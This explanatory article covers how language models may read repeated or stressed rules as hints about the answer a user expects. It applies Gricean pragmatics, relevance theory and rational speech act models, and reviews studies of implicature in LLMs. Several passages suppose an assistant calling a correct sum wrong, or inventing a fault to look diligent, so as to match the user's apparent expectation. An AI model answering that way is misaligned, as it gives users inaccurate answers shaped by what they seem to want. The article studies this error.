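# Why a language model may read a repeated or stressed rule as a hint about the expected answer

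## The basic idea and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and people steer it mostly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Many of these instructions are redundant, meaning that they tell the model to do what it would do without them. For example, a developer may tell a model to be accurate when its makers have already trained it for accuracy, or a user may ask it for the third time to check its work. One explanation of how a redundant rule could still affect the answer is that the model treats the rule as a sign that it matters in the case at hand, and infers from this which answer the person expects. The same explanation covers stressed rules, which their writers mark as important with capitals, exclamation marks, words such as "critical" or repetition. Its ideas come from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more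 than their words literally mean.

Suppose an assistant already points out every arithmetic mistake it finds. A user writes, "Remember, you must point out every mistake. Is 17 × 6 = 102 right?" The equation is correct, but a person who received that message could easily hesitate, because they might wonder why the user would bring up mistakes now unless there was one here.

For a language model to go wrong in the same way, four things have to happen:

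1. The model registers that the rule is redundant, since it would have pointed out a mistake anyway.
2. It treats the rule as something the user wrote for a reason.
3. From that reason it infers an expected answer, meaning the answer the user seems to want or believe. Here that is "no, the sum is wrong".
4. The inference changes the reply. The assistant calls a correct sum incorrect, or hedges, or hunts for some other fault to report, such as missing working.

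Any of these steps can fail. A model might infer that the user suspects an error and still answer "yes, it's right", as a decent accountant would. Words like "infer" here mean that the model's processing depends on who wrote the rule and why, in roughly the way a human reader's reasoning does. They imply nothing about experience. Even this may be too strong, because on the rival salience account the prompt's emphasis on the word "mistake" simply gives that word more weight in the processing, and the user's reasons play no part.

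### Who wrote the rule, and when

The text a model receives usually has more than one author. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is typically the same for every user. According to Lawfare, these prompts generally spell out a model's tone and its intended and unintended purposes. The user message is what the person then types.

In the running example, the reminder appears in the user message beside the sum, and its writer had the sum in view. If the same sentence were in the system prompt, its writer could not have known that the user would ask about 17 × 6. It would be boilerplate that goes into every prompt, and it would give the model no information about this sum. A careful reader would treat the two cases differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain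 of command" for ranking and reconciling instructions from several sources. The ranking helps when two instructions conflict, but a redundant rule conflicts with nothing, so the ranking leaves open what the rule's presence means.

If a language model reads rules as hints about the expected answer, it probably learned to do so in training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of it by people for other people. That writing presumably includes many exchanges in which someone repeats a rule because someone else is about to break it. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. This is often followed by preference training, in which people compare alternative responses and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. The habit could come from the human text or from the reward for giving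 people what they wanted, but these plausible origins are not evidence that the habit exists.

### Grice's maxims

The standard account of how such hints work among people is Paul Grice's. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversation is, at least to some degree, a joint effort with a purpose. The people taking part therefore expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He calls this the cooperative principle and sorts the more specific expectations under it into four groups of maxims. To show that they apply to cooperation in general, he gives each a counterpart from the garage or the kitchen:

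- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.
- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. A person in the middle of mixing a cake has no use for a good book.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make it plain what he is doing and get on with it.

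Grice framed the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he said this was too narrow and that the scheme should extend to influencing and directing what others do. Rules for an assistant belong in that extension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Grice defined "implicature" for cases where someone conveys one thing by saying that something else is so. That definition excludes orders and questions, though they can convey just as much. Applying the term to a reminder therefore stretches it a little, but the mechanism is very similar.

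### Implicature and flouting

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Grice's first example resembles a redundant reminder. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Since nobody had supposed that he had, a cooperative speaker must have some reason to mention prison, and in a suitable setting the listener concludes that the speaker thinks the friend is potentially dishonest.

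Grice sets the reasoning out as a general pattern. The speaker has said *p*, and there is no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating. Saying *p* would not be cooperative unless he thought that *q*. He knows that the listener can see this, and he has done nothing to stop the listener from thinking that *q*, so he has implicated *q*. If *p* is the reminder and *q* is "this sum contains a mistake", the pattern comes very close to explaining the assistant's error.

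A speaker may break a maxim quietly, in which case he is liable to mislead, as a liar does when he breaks the maxim of Quality. Or he may flout it, which means failing to follow it so openly that the listener is bound to notice and look for a reason. Grice's example is a letter of recommendation for a philosophy post that praises the candidate's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The writer taught the candidate and knows that the reader wants more, so he must be conveying something he is reluctant to write down, namely that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

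The user's reminder about mistakes fits neither description well. It isn't hidden, but it is much less blatant than that letter, because people often repeat themselves out of habit. The user may also not know that the assistant points out mistakes unprompted, in which case the rule is redundant for the assistant but informative as far as the user can tell. Grice's pattern requires both parties to share the relevant background and to know or assume that they share it. To draw the inference properly, a model would need to estimate what the user knows about it, in addition to knowing its own habits.

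### Is saying too much a violation at all?

Grice was unsure whether to include the second half of Quantity, the rule against giving more information than the purpose requires. Saying too much might merely waste time. But he noted that it can also raise side issues, and that hearers may be misled into thinking there is "some particular POINT" in the excess. The assistant treats the reminder in much the same way. Grice also suspected that the maxim of Relation, the rule that speakers should be relevant, already covers such cases. If so, the listener is trying to work out what the extra information is relevant to.

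Grice's own example of excess is a man who, when asked whether something is true, says that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such. A listener who thinks the extra assurance is unplanned may start to doubt that the man is as certain as he claims. One who thinks it is deliberate will take it as an indirect way of conveying that the matter is controversial. Similarly, the user may intend the reminder as a hint, or it may simply reveal the user's worry about the sum. Strictly, only the deliberate hint is an implicature, but the assistant arrives at the same expected answer in both cases.

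That answer is only one of several that the reminder would support. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) take up Grice's doubt and observe that redundancy does not clearly hinder understanding. They distinguish several ways in which a listener can deal with an apparent breach of a maxim. The listener can supply an extra meaning that the speaker may have intended, such as that the sum is wrong. The listener can also decide that the speaker is uncooperative, perhaps a user who pastes the same text everywhere without thinking. Or the listener can revise a background belief, for instance by concluding that assistants often do miss mistakes and that this user has suffered from it. In that last case, the reminder is about the assistant's record and has no bearing on 102. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense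 of a remark, what the speaker implicates is no more definite than "one or another of these". A model that settles on "the sum is wrong" has picked one of these explanations, and whether it is the most likely one depends on how often people give such reminders when nothing is wrong.

Critics have raised a related objection to the whole method. Listeners commonly gather from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, and the textbook explanation is that the speaker would have said "all" if he could. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same derivation would show equally well that it is not the case that several athletes smoke, and hardly anyone ever means or hears that. The steps look convincing largely because everyone already knows the conclusion. This is a reason not to read too much into the neat fit between Grice's pattern and the running example. A derivation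 from the reminder to "the sum is wrong" is easy to write, but that doesn't make it likely that a model, or a person, goes through it.

### Taking the hint back

A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" conveys that she isn't coming, unless she adds that she might be able to leave early. The addition removes that implication without contradicting anything she said.

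The user can cancel the implicature in the same way by adding "I say this in every message." The assistant must still point out every mistake, but the reminder now has an explanation unrelated to 17 × 6, so a listener who had begun to suspect the sum no longer has a reason to. Grice recognised that context can also cancel an implicature without an added clause. This may well happen when the reminder is in a system prompt, or when the user has already attached it to nine earlier sums, most of them correct.

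### Relevance theory

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) keep Grice's view that listeners infer a speaker's intentions, but replace his maxims and cooperative principle with a trade-off between benefit and effort. A message is more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. Anyone who openly addresses another person is asking for attention, which encourages the presumption that the message will be worth it. In their example, if you happen to notice my empty glass, you may conclude that I might like a drink, but if I wave it at you, you can generally conclude that I would like one.

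Repeating a word takes the listener effort and adds no new content, so, as Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue in *Relevance*, the listener looks for some additional effect that makes the effort worthwhile. This effect varies with the sentence. "I shall never, never smoke again" conveys how firmly the speaker is committed. "There's a fox, a fox in the garden" conveys that the fox matters more than the listener would have realised unaided, perhaps because the chickens are in danger. A user who writes "Point out every mistake, EVERY mistake" could be understood as insisting, like the smoker, that the rule has no exceptions, or as warning, like the speaker who mentions the fox, that something in this particular sum needs attention. Only the warning suggests an expected answer. The user may also just have a low opinion of the assistant, since Sperber and Wilson point out that how much a speaker spells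 out reveals what she thinks the listener can supply alone, and that a misjudgement can come across as patronising.

In the doctoral thesis *The Pragmatics of Repetition, Emphasis, and Intensification*, Jackson (2016) prefers this account to a list of special rules for each kind of repetition, but finds it incomplete because it doesn't fully explain how a listener gets from the repetition to one particular reading. The account's examples are also words and short phrases repeated side by side, whereas a long prompt may state a rule near the top and again several paragraphs later.

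Applying the theory to language models takes an extra step. Wilson and Sperber trace the human search for relevance to evolution, which favoured minds that use their effort efficiently. A language model has no such history, so if it does treat a repeated rule as a message about the current case, it must have learned to do so in training.

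## How a redundant rule can carry information

A listener can learn something about the case at hand from a reminder only if people give it more often in some cases than in others. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, lets us calculate how much the reminder should change the listener's estimate. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose one in five users who ask the assistant about a sum suspects the sum contains a mistake. Suspicious users write "Remember, you must point out every mistake" half the time, and the others write it a tenth of the time. Out of 100 users, 20 are suspicious, and 10 of these write the reminder. Of the other 80, 8 write it. The probability that a user who wrote the reminder suspects a mistake is therefore 10/18, or about 0.56, compared with 0.2 before the reminder.

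Since the rule is redundant, the information can only come from the user's decision to write it. Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) argue in *This better be interesting* that listeners generally take a speaker's decision to speak as a cue that something informative will follow. Not writing a reminder is informative too. Of the 82 users who write none, 10 (about 0.12) are suspicious.

Now suppose half of all users paste the same block of text, which includes the reminder, into every message. A suspicious user then sends the reminder with probability 0.75 (half of them always do, and the other half do so half the time), and an unsuspicious user with probability 0.55. The probability of suspicion after a reminder falls to 0.15/0.59, or about 0.25, hardly more than the original 0.2. If every user pasted the block, it would be 0.2.

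How much information a reminder carries depends on the ratio between its two probabilities. Suspicion made a user five times as likely to write one in the first example, but only about 1.4 times as likely in the second. A reminder is informative only to the extent that its presence depends on the case, however important the rule is. Human listeners show a similar pattern. *Production expectations modulate contrastive inference* (Kreiss and Degen) reports that the strength of the inference people draw from an adjective depends on how much more they expect a speaker to use it for one object than for another. People also differ in how much they say, and *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* (Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus, 2016) examines how listeners adjust to a talker who habitually says too much or too little.

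The invented figure of 0.1 for unsuspicious users may well be too low. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* reports that about 12% of the utterances in a set of radio conversations about personal finance were redundant, meaning that earlier remarks had already stated or implied their content. According to *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, such utterances mainly serve to confirm that both people believe something, or to bring it back to the centre of attention. A user could write a reminder for either purpose without suspecting anything. If unsuspicious users wrote the reminder a quarter of the time, the probability that a user who wrote it was suspicious would be one in three.

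A system could also arrive at the right probabilities without reasoning about anyone's motives. If reminders often come before mistakes in its training text, it could learn to expect a mistake after a reminder. Bayes' theorem shows what a well-informed listener should conclude, but not whether or how a language model reaches that conclusion.

### The rational speech act model

So far the probabilities of a reminder have been assumptions. The rational speech act (RSA) model, a mathematical version of Grice's account of implicature, derives such probabilities from the speaker's goals. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model's basic form as three layers. Below, *s* is a possible state of the world, *u* is an utterance, P(*s*) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and ∝ means "is proportional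 to".

The literal listener, L₀, rules out every state in which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps its earlier beliefs. T(*u*, *s*) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it isn't:

L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ T(*u*, *s*) × P(*s*)

The speaker, S₁, knows the state and chooses an utterance by weighing how well it would inform the literal listener against its cost C(*u*), such as the effort of a longer sentence:

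S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. When α is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and when α is large, the speaker almost always chooses the best one.

The pragmatic listener, L₁, then applies Bayes' theorem to the speaker's choice:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *s*) × P(*s*)

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, illustrates this with four cookies. Alex may have eaten any number from none to four, all equally likely, and the speaker can say that Alex ate "none", "some" or "all" of them. Utterance costs are zero and α is 1. On hearing "some", the literal listener gives a probability of 0.25 to each number from one to four. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2, because "all" identifies the number with certainty. A speaker who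 knows that Alex ate one, two or three can only say "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "all four" a weight of 0.2, against 1 for each of the other three numbers, and its probability drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. The implicature that Alex didn't eat them all is thus a matter of degree in this model.

Scontras and colleagues point out that, in the speaker's formula, the requirement of truth corresponds to Grice's maxim of Quality, informativeness to Quantity, and low cost to Manner.

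### Why the basic model gets nothing from a reminder

In the basic model, "You must point out every mistake" applies whether or not 17 × 6 is 102, so the reminder doesn't change the literal listener's beliefs about the sum. The speaker therefore gains nothing by giving it, and giving it takes the same effort whether the sum is right or wrong. If that effort lowers the speaker's utility by 1 relative to silence, and α is 1, the speaker gives the reminder about 27% of the time in both cases. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the pragmatic listener learns nothing about the sum from the reminder.

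In *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) run into the same difficulty with stories such as "John went shopping. He paid the cashier." Shoppers normally pay, so the second sentence is redundant, yet readers tend to conclude that John doesn't usually pay. In this kind of inference, called an atypicality inference, a listener takes an ordinary event to be unusual for someone because the speaker bothered to mention it. The basic model can conclude that John paid on this occasion, but it cannot revise a belief about his habits, because the sentence is literally compatible with any habit.

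Their solution builds on *Wonky worlds* (Degen, Tessler and Goodman, 2015). In that paper's experiments, readers told that "Some of the marbles sank" in water mostly concluded that some had floated. The basic model fails to predict this, because people expect nearly all marbles to sink, and in the model that expectation is strong enough to overwhelm the "not all" implicature. Degen and colleagues therefore let the model's listener consider a second possibility, that the usual expectations don't apply, perhaps because the marbles are hollow. With two parameters fitted to the responses, the average squared error in the predicted number of objects fell from 14.53 to 2.15. In a further experiment, people rated whether the objects were normal, and their ratings were close to the new model's predictions, which makes it less likely that the extra possibility merely helped the fit.

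Kravtchenko and Demberg make the uncertain background more specific. Their listener jointly infers whether John paid this time and how often he pays in general, which they call the habituality of paying. The speaker can say nothing (cost 0), state plainly that he paid (cost 3), add an exclamation mark (cost 4), or begin with "Oh yeah" (cost 4.5), and α is 7. Suppose cost enters in the usual way, multiplying each option's weight by e to the power −C, and John has just paid. If he pays on 95% of his trips, the speaker mentions the payment about 10% of the time, because the listener would have assumed it anyway. If he pays on only half of them, that rises to about 91%. A listener who hears about the payment therefore has good reason to think that John is an unreliable payer.

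In the reminder's case, the assistant's record plays the role of John's habit, and it has no bearing on 102. *Presupposition Triggering Reflects Pragmatic Reasoning About Utterance Utility* (Warstadt, 2022) uses similar reasoning to explain how listeners pick up what a speaker takes for granted. Listeners assume that the utterance was useful given what the speaker thinks both sides know, and they adjust their own understanding to fit.

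To infer anything about the sum, the listener must also assume that the user's reason for writing the reminder depended on the sum. A reminder makes a difference only if there is a mistake that the assistant would otherwise have missed. If a user thinks there is a 30% chance of a mistake and a 20% chance that the assistant would overlook it, the reminder has a 6% chance of being useful. If the user knows that the assistant never overlooks a mistake, that chance is zero, however much the user doubts the sum. So a reminder from a sensible user is evidence that the user doubts both the sum and the assistant, but if the doubt about the assistant is strong, very little doubt about the sum is enough to explain the reminder.

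### Exclamation marks and capitals

Adding habits to the model still doesn't explain stress. Readers infer more strongly that John doesn't usually pay when they read "He paid the cashier!" than when the same sentence ends with a full stop, but in Kravtchenko and Demberg's first model the exclamation mark has virtually no effect. The two sentences are true in the same circumstances, so they inform the literal listener equally well and differ only in the effort they take to produce. The extra effort makes the speaker less likely to choose the exclamation mark, but by the same factor whatever John's habits are. That factor cancels out when the listener applies Bayes' theorem, just as text that appears in every message does. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, had already proved a general result of this kind for basic RSA models and sentences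 with the same literal meaning.

The remedy is to allow for inattention. *The strategic use of noise in pragmatic reasoning* (Bergen and Goodman, 2014) had explained spoken emphasis by modelling conversation over a noisy channel, in which a listener may mishear what someone says. Kravtchenko and Demberg apply the same mathematics to a reader who fails to notice or remember a sentence. In their model, a reader mistakes the plain sentence for no sentence at all with a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the exclaimed version. Missing the sentence hardly matters if John always pays, but if he rarely pays, a reader who misses it will probably draw the wrong conclusion, so an exclamation mark is more worth the extra effort. Speakers in the model therefore use exclamation marks more for unusual events, and listeners who know this draw a stronger inference from them.

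Capitals in a rule could therefore mean something. A user may write "point out EVERY mistake" because overlooking the rule would be especially harmful in this case. But the inference again depends on the writer using capitals selectively. If a developer capitalises every rule, the capitals convey very little about any one of them. The model is also only a demonstration. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose the costs and the probabilities of misreading because they seemed plausible, did not attempt a quantitative fit, and describe the role of attention as an assumption that needs testing. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reports a newer experiment, also identifies emphasis as one of the cues that lead people to such inferences, though this finding doesn't settle why emphasis has that effect.

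Schwarz describes another way around the proof in the blog post *Pragmatic non-equivalence despite semantic equivalence*. He notes that the proof assumes the listener knows exactly how much the speaker dislikes longer sentences, and he builds a small model in which the listener is unsure whether the speaker is "chatty", meaning indifferent to length. A choice between two equivalent expressions then reveals something about the speaker, which affects how the listener understands the message. His example concerns "a pocket" and "pockets", but prompts raise the same uncertainty, since three exclamation marks after a rule may reflect how a person writes more than anything about the rule.

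### Competing readings of one reminder

Even a listener who is sure that the reminder had a purpose has several purposes to choose from, and they favour different answers:

| Reading | What the user has in mind | Answer it favours for 17 × 6 = 102 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applies here | This sum looks wrong | "No, it's wrong" |
| The user expects the assistant to break the rule | Assistants are careless, or too eager to agree | Whatever a careful check finds, here "yes" |
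| The assistant broke the rule before | It missed a mistake earlier | Again "yes", perhaps with the working shown |
| This is a test | The user wants to see how the assistant behaves | "No" if the assistant thinks the tester planted a mistake, "yes" if it thinks the tester wants to catch it inventing one |
| This is boilerplate | Nothing about this sum | "Yes" |

Only the first reading directly favours calling the sum wrong. The second and third are reasons to check more carefully, and a careful check of a correct sum ends in "yes". They could still lead to a wrong answer if the assistant tries to prove its diligence by finding something to criticise. The test reading could favour either answer, depending on what the assistant thinks the tester is looking for.

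Evidence for one of these readings weakens the others. If the assistant overlooked a mistake two messages ago, that is enough to explain the reminder, and there is much less reason to suspect 102. He and Kaiser (2025), in *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, study this trade-off by letting an RSA listener revise its beliefs about the world, about how rational the speaker is, or both. In the model that combines the two, the listener revises its beliefs about the world less when it estimates the speaker to be less rational. Contrary to earlier work, they also find that utterances of little use don't always trigger extra inferences, which counts against treating every redundant sentence as a hint.

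Some redundancy is useful. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) presents an RSA model of speakers who mention a detail such as an object's colour when its name alone would have identified it. If words fit objects only more or less well, the extra word makes the right object easier to find, so a sensible speaker will often include it. A user who repeats a rule may likewise be making sure that the assistant takes it in. The noisy-channel model also allows for this, since people have reason to repeat what a listener might miss.

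An ideal Bayesian listener considers every reading and weights each by its probability. Actual listeners may do something much simpler. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, object that the standard RSA account assumes full rationality and leaves no room for differences between people. They use ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, to simulate a reader who tries the literal interpretation first. If that seems pointless, the reader looks for an explanation that would make the sentence worth saying, and stops after finding one or running out of patience. In the data they model, half of the responses showed an atypicality inference. If such a listener happened to think of "the sum is wrong" first, it would accept that reading without weighing the others, and could end up far more confident than 0.56.

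### What the user believes and what is true

So far, the discussion has concerned what the user suspects. Whether the sum is wrong is a separate question, but the basic RSA model doesn't distinguish the two because it assumes the speaker always knows the true state. Traditional accounts of implicature make this assumption explicit. Degen explains that a listener who infers "Alex didn't eat them all" from "Alex ate some of the cookies" must assume that the speaker would know if Alex had eaten them all. Linguists call this the competence assumption, or the epistemic step.

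The inference doesn't hold if the assumption is false. Scontras and colleagues give the example of a speaker who sees crumbs on John's plate, but not the pizza box, and says that John ate some of the pizza. A listener who knows the speaker didn't see the box has no reason to conclude that there is pizza left. Later versions of the model treat competence as a matter of degree: the speaker acts on an observation that may be incomplete, and the listener can also infer from the utterance what the speaker probably observed.

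We can extend the invented numbers. Suppose that one sum in ten is wrong, and that users suspect a mistake in 65% of the wrong sums and 15% of the right ones, so that 20% of users are suspicious overall, as before. If the assistant knew that this user was suspicious, the probability of a mistake would be about 0.33. But it has only the reminder to go on, which raises the probability that the user suspects a mistake from 0.2 to 0.56. Assuming that the reminder depends on the sum only through the user's suspicion, the probability that there is a mistake rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If half of all users pasted the reminder into every message, that probability would rise only to about 0.12. If users were equally likely to suspect right and wrong sums, it would stay at 0.1, however clearly they expressed their doubts.

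A user's suspicion is therefore fair evidence of a mistake if it tends to arise where there really are mistakes. Suspicion from an accountant who has just worked out the total by hand is better evidence than suspicion from a pupil who distrusts all arithmetic. In the running example, the user also asks whether the sum is right, which suggests that they don't know. The user's wishes are even weaker evidence. Someone may hope that the assistant will find a mistake, perhaps to win an argument, but that hope is unrelated to the value of 17 × 6.

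The assistant can also do the multiplication itself. Suppose its check gives the wrong verdict one time in a thousand, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. If the check finds the sum correct, the probability of a mistake is about 1 in 4,000 with the reminder and about 1 in 9,000 without it. The reminder more than doubles the probability, but both figures are far too low to justify a "no". The reminder could matter more if the user asked whether a total matched a pile of receipts that the assistant couldn't see. The user might have looked through them, so a hint of doubt could be the best evidence the assistant has, though the sensible reply would still be to ask for the receipts.

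## Whether instruction-tuned models draw implicatures

To infer from a reminder which answer its writer expects, a model has to work out something the writer meant but didn't say. Researchers have tested language models on this for several years, mostly with exchanges whose unstated meaning is obvious to people. The tests contain no reminders, so they bear only on the third step of the chain, the inference about the speaker. It would be hard to believe that models could take a hint from a repeated rule if they failed these tests, but passing only leaves the explanation possible, since a model that can draw such inferences may still not draw one from a reminder.

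### A yes-or-no test

Suppose someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves." The reply means no, although it doesn't contain the word. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 such exchanges. They wrote each one out twice, once ending in "which means no" and once in "which means yes", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. They couldn't see the probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those two write the answer. Random guessing would score 50%, and twenty human annotators averaged 86.2%.

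They sorted the models into four groups by training. The ranges below cover the best-performing size of each model. The "examples" are solved exchanges placed in the prompt before the question.

| Training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only (base models) | 51–61% | 53–69% |
| Further training on conversations | 53% | 53% |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per dataset | 56–61% | 47–62% |
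| Instruction tuning, one instruction per example | 60–82% | 74–82% |

GPT-4 had the highest score, about 82%. When the prompt also showed it how to reason through each example before answering, it reached 86.5%, level with the average person. One exchange that models kept getting wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it." There is a bus, so the answer is yes. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt, but got it right with five of them once it wrote out its reasoning. The older text-davinci-001 did worse with reasoning, falling from 74.5% to 67.3%.

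Some implicatures need hardly any context, such as "some" implying "not all". Others depend on the situation. For example, "I've gotta get up early" turns down a nightcap only because drinking late makes it harder to get up early. Ruis and colleagues found that both people and models often did worse on the second kind. GPT-4's gap between the two kinds stayed large however many examples it was given, and on the second kind it did no better than a much weaker model from the company Cohere. Its overall lead came mostly from the first kind. The reminder about mistakes is of the second, harder kind, since what it conveys depends on where it appears.

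### What instruction tuning contributes

The last group in the table did best, but its models also differed from the others in size, training data and other respects, and their makers have kept many of the details secret. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison. Their best evidence is a pair of Cohere models, because they say the second is the first with instruction tuning added. Without examples, the first model scored 58.5% and the tuned one 60.2%. With five examples, they scored 65.1% and 75.4%.

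The five examples probably didn't teach the tuned model to understand implicatures. It did just as well when Ruis and colleagues gave it examples with random answers, so the examples probably showed it what form the answer should take. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, found that answer form also affected scores when they repeated the test on newer models. Without examples, Cohere's Command R+ scored between 72% and 86% under three of the six wordings but around 1% under the other three, where it hardly ever wrote "yes" or "no", so its average of 50.8%, though close to chance, did not come from guessing. When the researchers added "with yes or no" to the three low-scoring prompts, it scored about 80% on them.

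With the clearer prompts, GPT-4 reached 86.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.6% without examples, about the same as the human average. But Korde and Resnik question some of the dataset's answers. For instance, it labels "We're still shopping around" as a yes to "Have you found another school for the children?", when most people would surely take it as a no. Many of the exchanges come from film scripts, which may have been in the models' training data. The test can separate a model that misses most implicatures from one that catches most, but it isn't reliable enough to rank models that score in the eighties.

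Other work gives instruction tuning a smaller role. *PUB* (2024), a benchmark covering several areas of pragmatics, reports that tuning helps smaller models but that the advantage shrinks with size, until base and tuned models perform about equally well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names model size as an important predictor of pragmatic ability, along with some forms of fine-tuning, including one that trains directly on preferences between responses. These results would fit together if a large model learns much of the ability from ordinary text and tuning makes it easier to bring out. In that case, a habit of reading hints into reminders needn't come from preference training alone.

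### Seven kinds of indirect meaning

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) compared seven models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions, which show more about how a model goes wrong than yes-or-no questions do. The tasks, of 20 to 40 questions each, covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, links between sentences, and breaches of Grice's maxims. In one of the maxims questions, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte here is unbelievable. The correct option is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it. Another option takes her literally, and the rest are tempting for other reasons, such as repeating words from the story.

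The smallest models did no better than chance, while the two best, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL, came close to human performance on some tasks. The models did worst on humour, irony and the maxims, which all involve a speaker doing something the listener wouldn't expect. When the better models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal meaning. Flan-T5 XL's success is surprising because a larger version of Flan-T5 scored only about 61% on the yes-or-no test. The two tests evidently measure somewhat different abilities, so neither score should be treated as a model's overall level of pragmatic skill.

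When Hu and colleagues shuffled the sentences and words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on every task except metaphor. The models may therefore have relied partly on which words tend to go together, without working out why Jane changed the subject. Removing the stories altogether lowered their scores, most of all for irony, in roughly the same pattern as for people, so the models were using the context somehow. The researchers leave open whether the models can roughly represent what other people think or only respond to cues in the language. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose between the inference and salience explanations of how models respond to a repeated rule.

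### Newer models and harder tests

In July 2026, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, published results that include GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their 271 items each pair a remark with a belief that it implies, and the model has to say whether the belief is true or false. Five people rated how likely each belief was. The table compares them with the best model on each kind of item:

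| Source of the implied meaning | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", conveying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated causes in news articles | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Short invented dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence that the models drew implicatures, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got all of those items right when the researchers left out the remark and its context. A belief such as "not all places do this" is plausible by itself, so a model can accept it without inferring it from the remark.

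All the other models in the main comparison scored below 50% on the telephone conversations. The implied belief is always the right answer in this test, so these models read too little into what the speakers said, usually rejecting beliefs that people would accept.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a speaker takes an implicature back, as the user in the running example could by adding "I say this in every message." In one item, someone offers to help and is told that a friend was looking for a person to do a certain job, which implies that the listener could do it. The speaker then adds that the friend must be done by now. To succeed, a model had to accept the implied belief at first and then find it less likely after the addition. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did both in 76% of the invented dialogues and 40% of the telephone conversations,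 compared with 90% and 72% for people. Even when the addition explicitly denied the implied belief, most models sometimes failed to become less confident in it. Explaining a reminder may therefore fail to remove the suspicion that the reminder raised, although the researchers didn't test reminders.

GPT-5.4 kept its view on 96% of the telephone items when the next remark was irrelevant, but adjusted it correctly on only 32% when the remark strengthened the implied belief. The lower figure may be partly due to the method, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers per item. If all ten answers were already "true", the estimate could not rise.

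### Reading too much into a question

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, found the opposite fault. They kept a question the same and varied the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is playing a game, but closer to a confession when a panicked student says it to her classmates. Each model chose among five interpretations, one of them literal. On 400 difficult items, the best model was OpenAI's o3 with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%.

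Models often chose meanings that were possible but stronger than the situation justified. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. The models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." They seem to have given the word "confidently" too much weight and read a kind question as an insult. A model that made the same mistake with the reminder would read a routine request for care as a hint that the sum is wrong.

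The scores exaggerate how far models trail people. Arai and Ren chose difficult items partly because models and people disagreed on them, and kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed. On their full set, GPT-4o got about 82% right. The format also makes over-reading errors more likely, since three of the four wrong options are non-literal. Still, the examples suggest that how a model responds to a hint depends on the setting, and that it is no longer safe to describe models simply as too literal.

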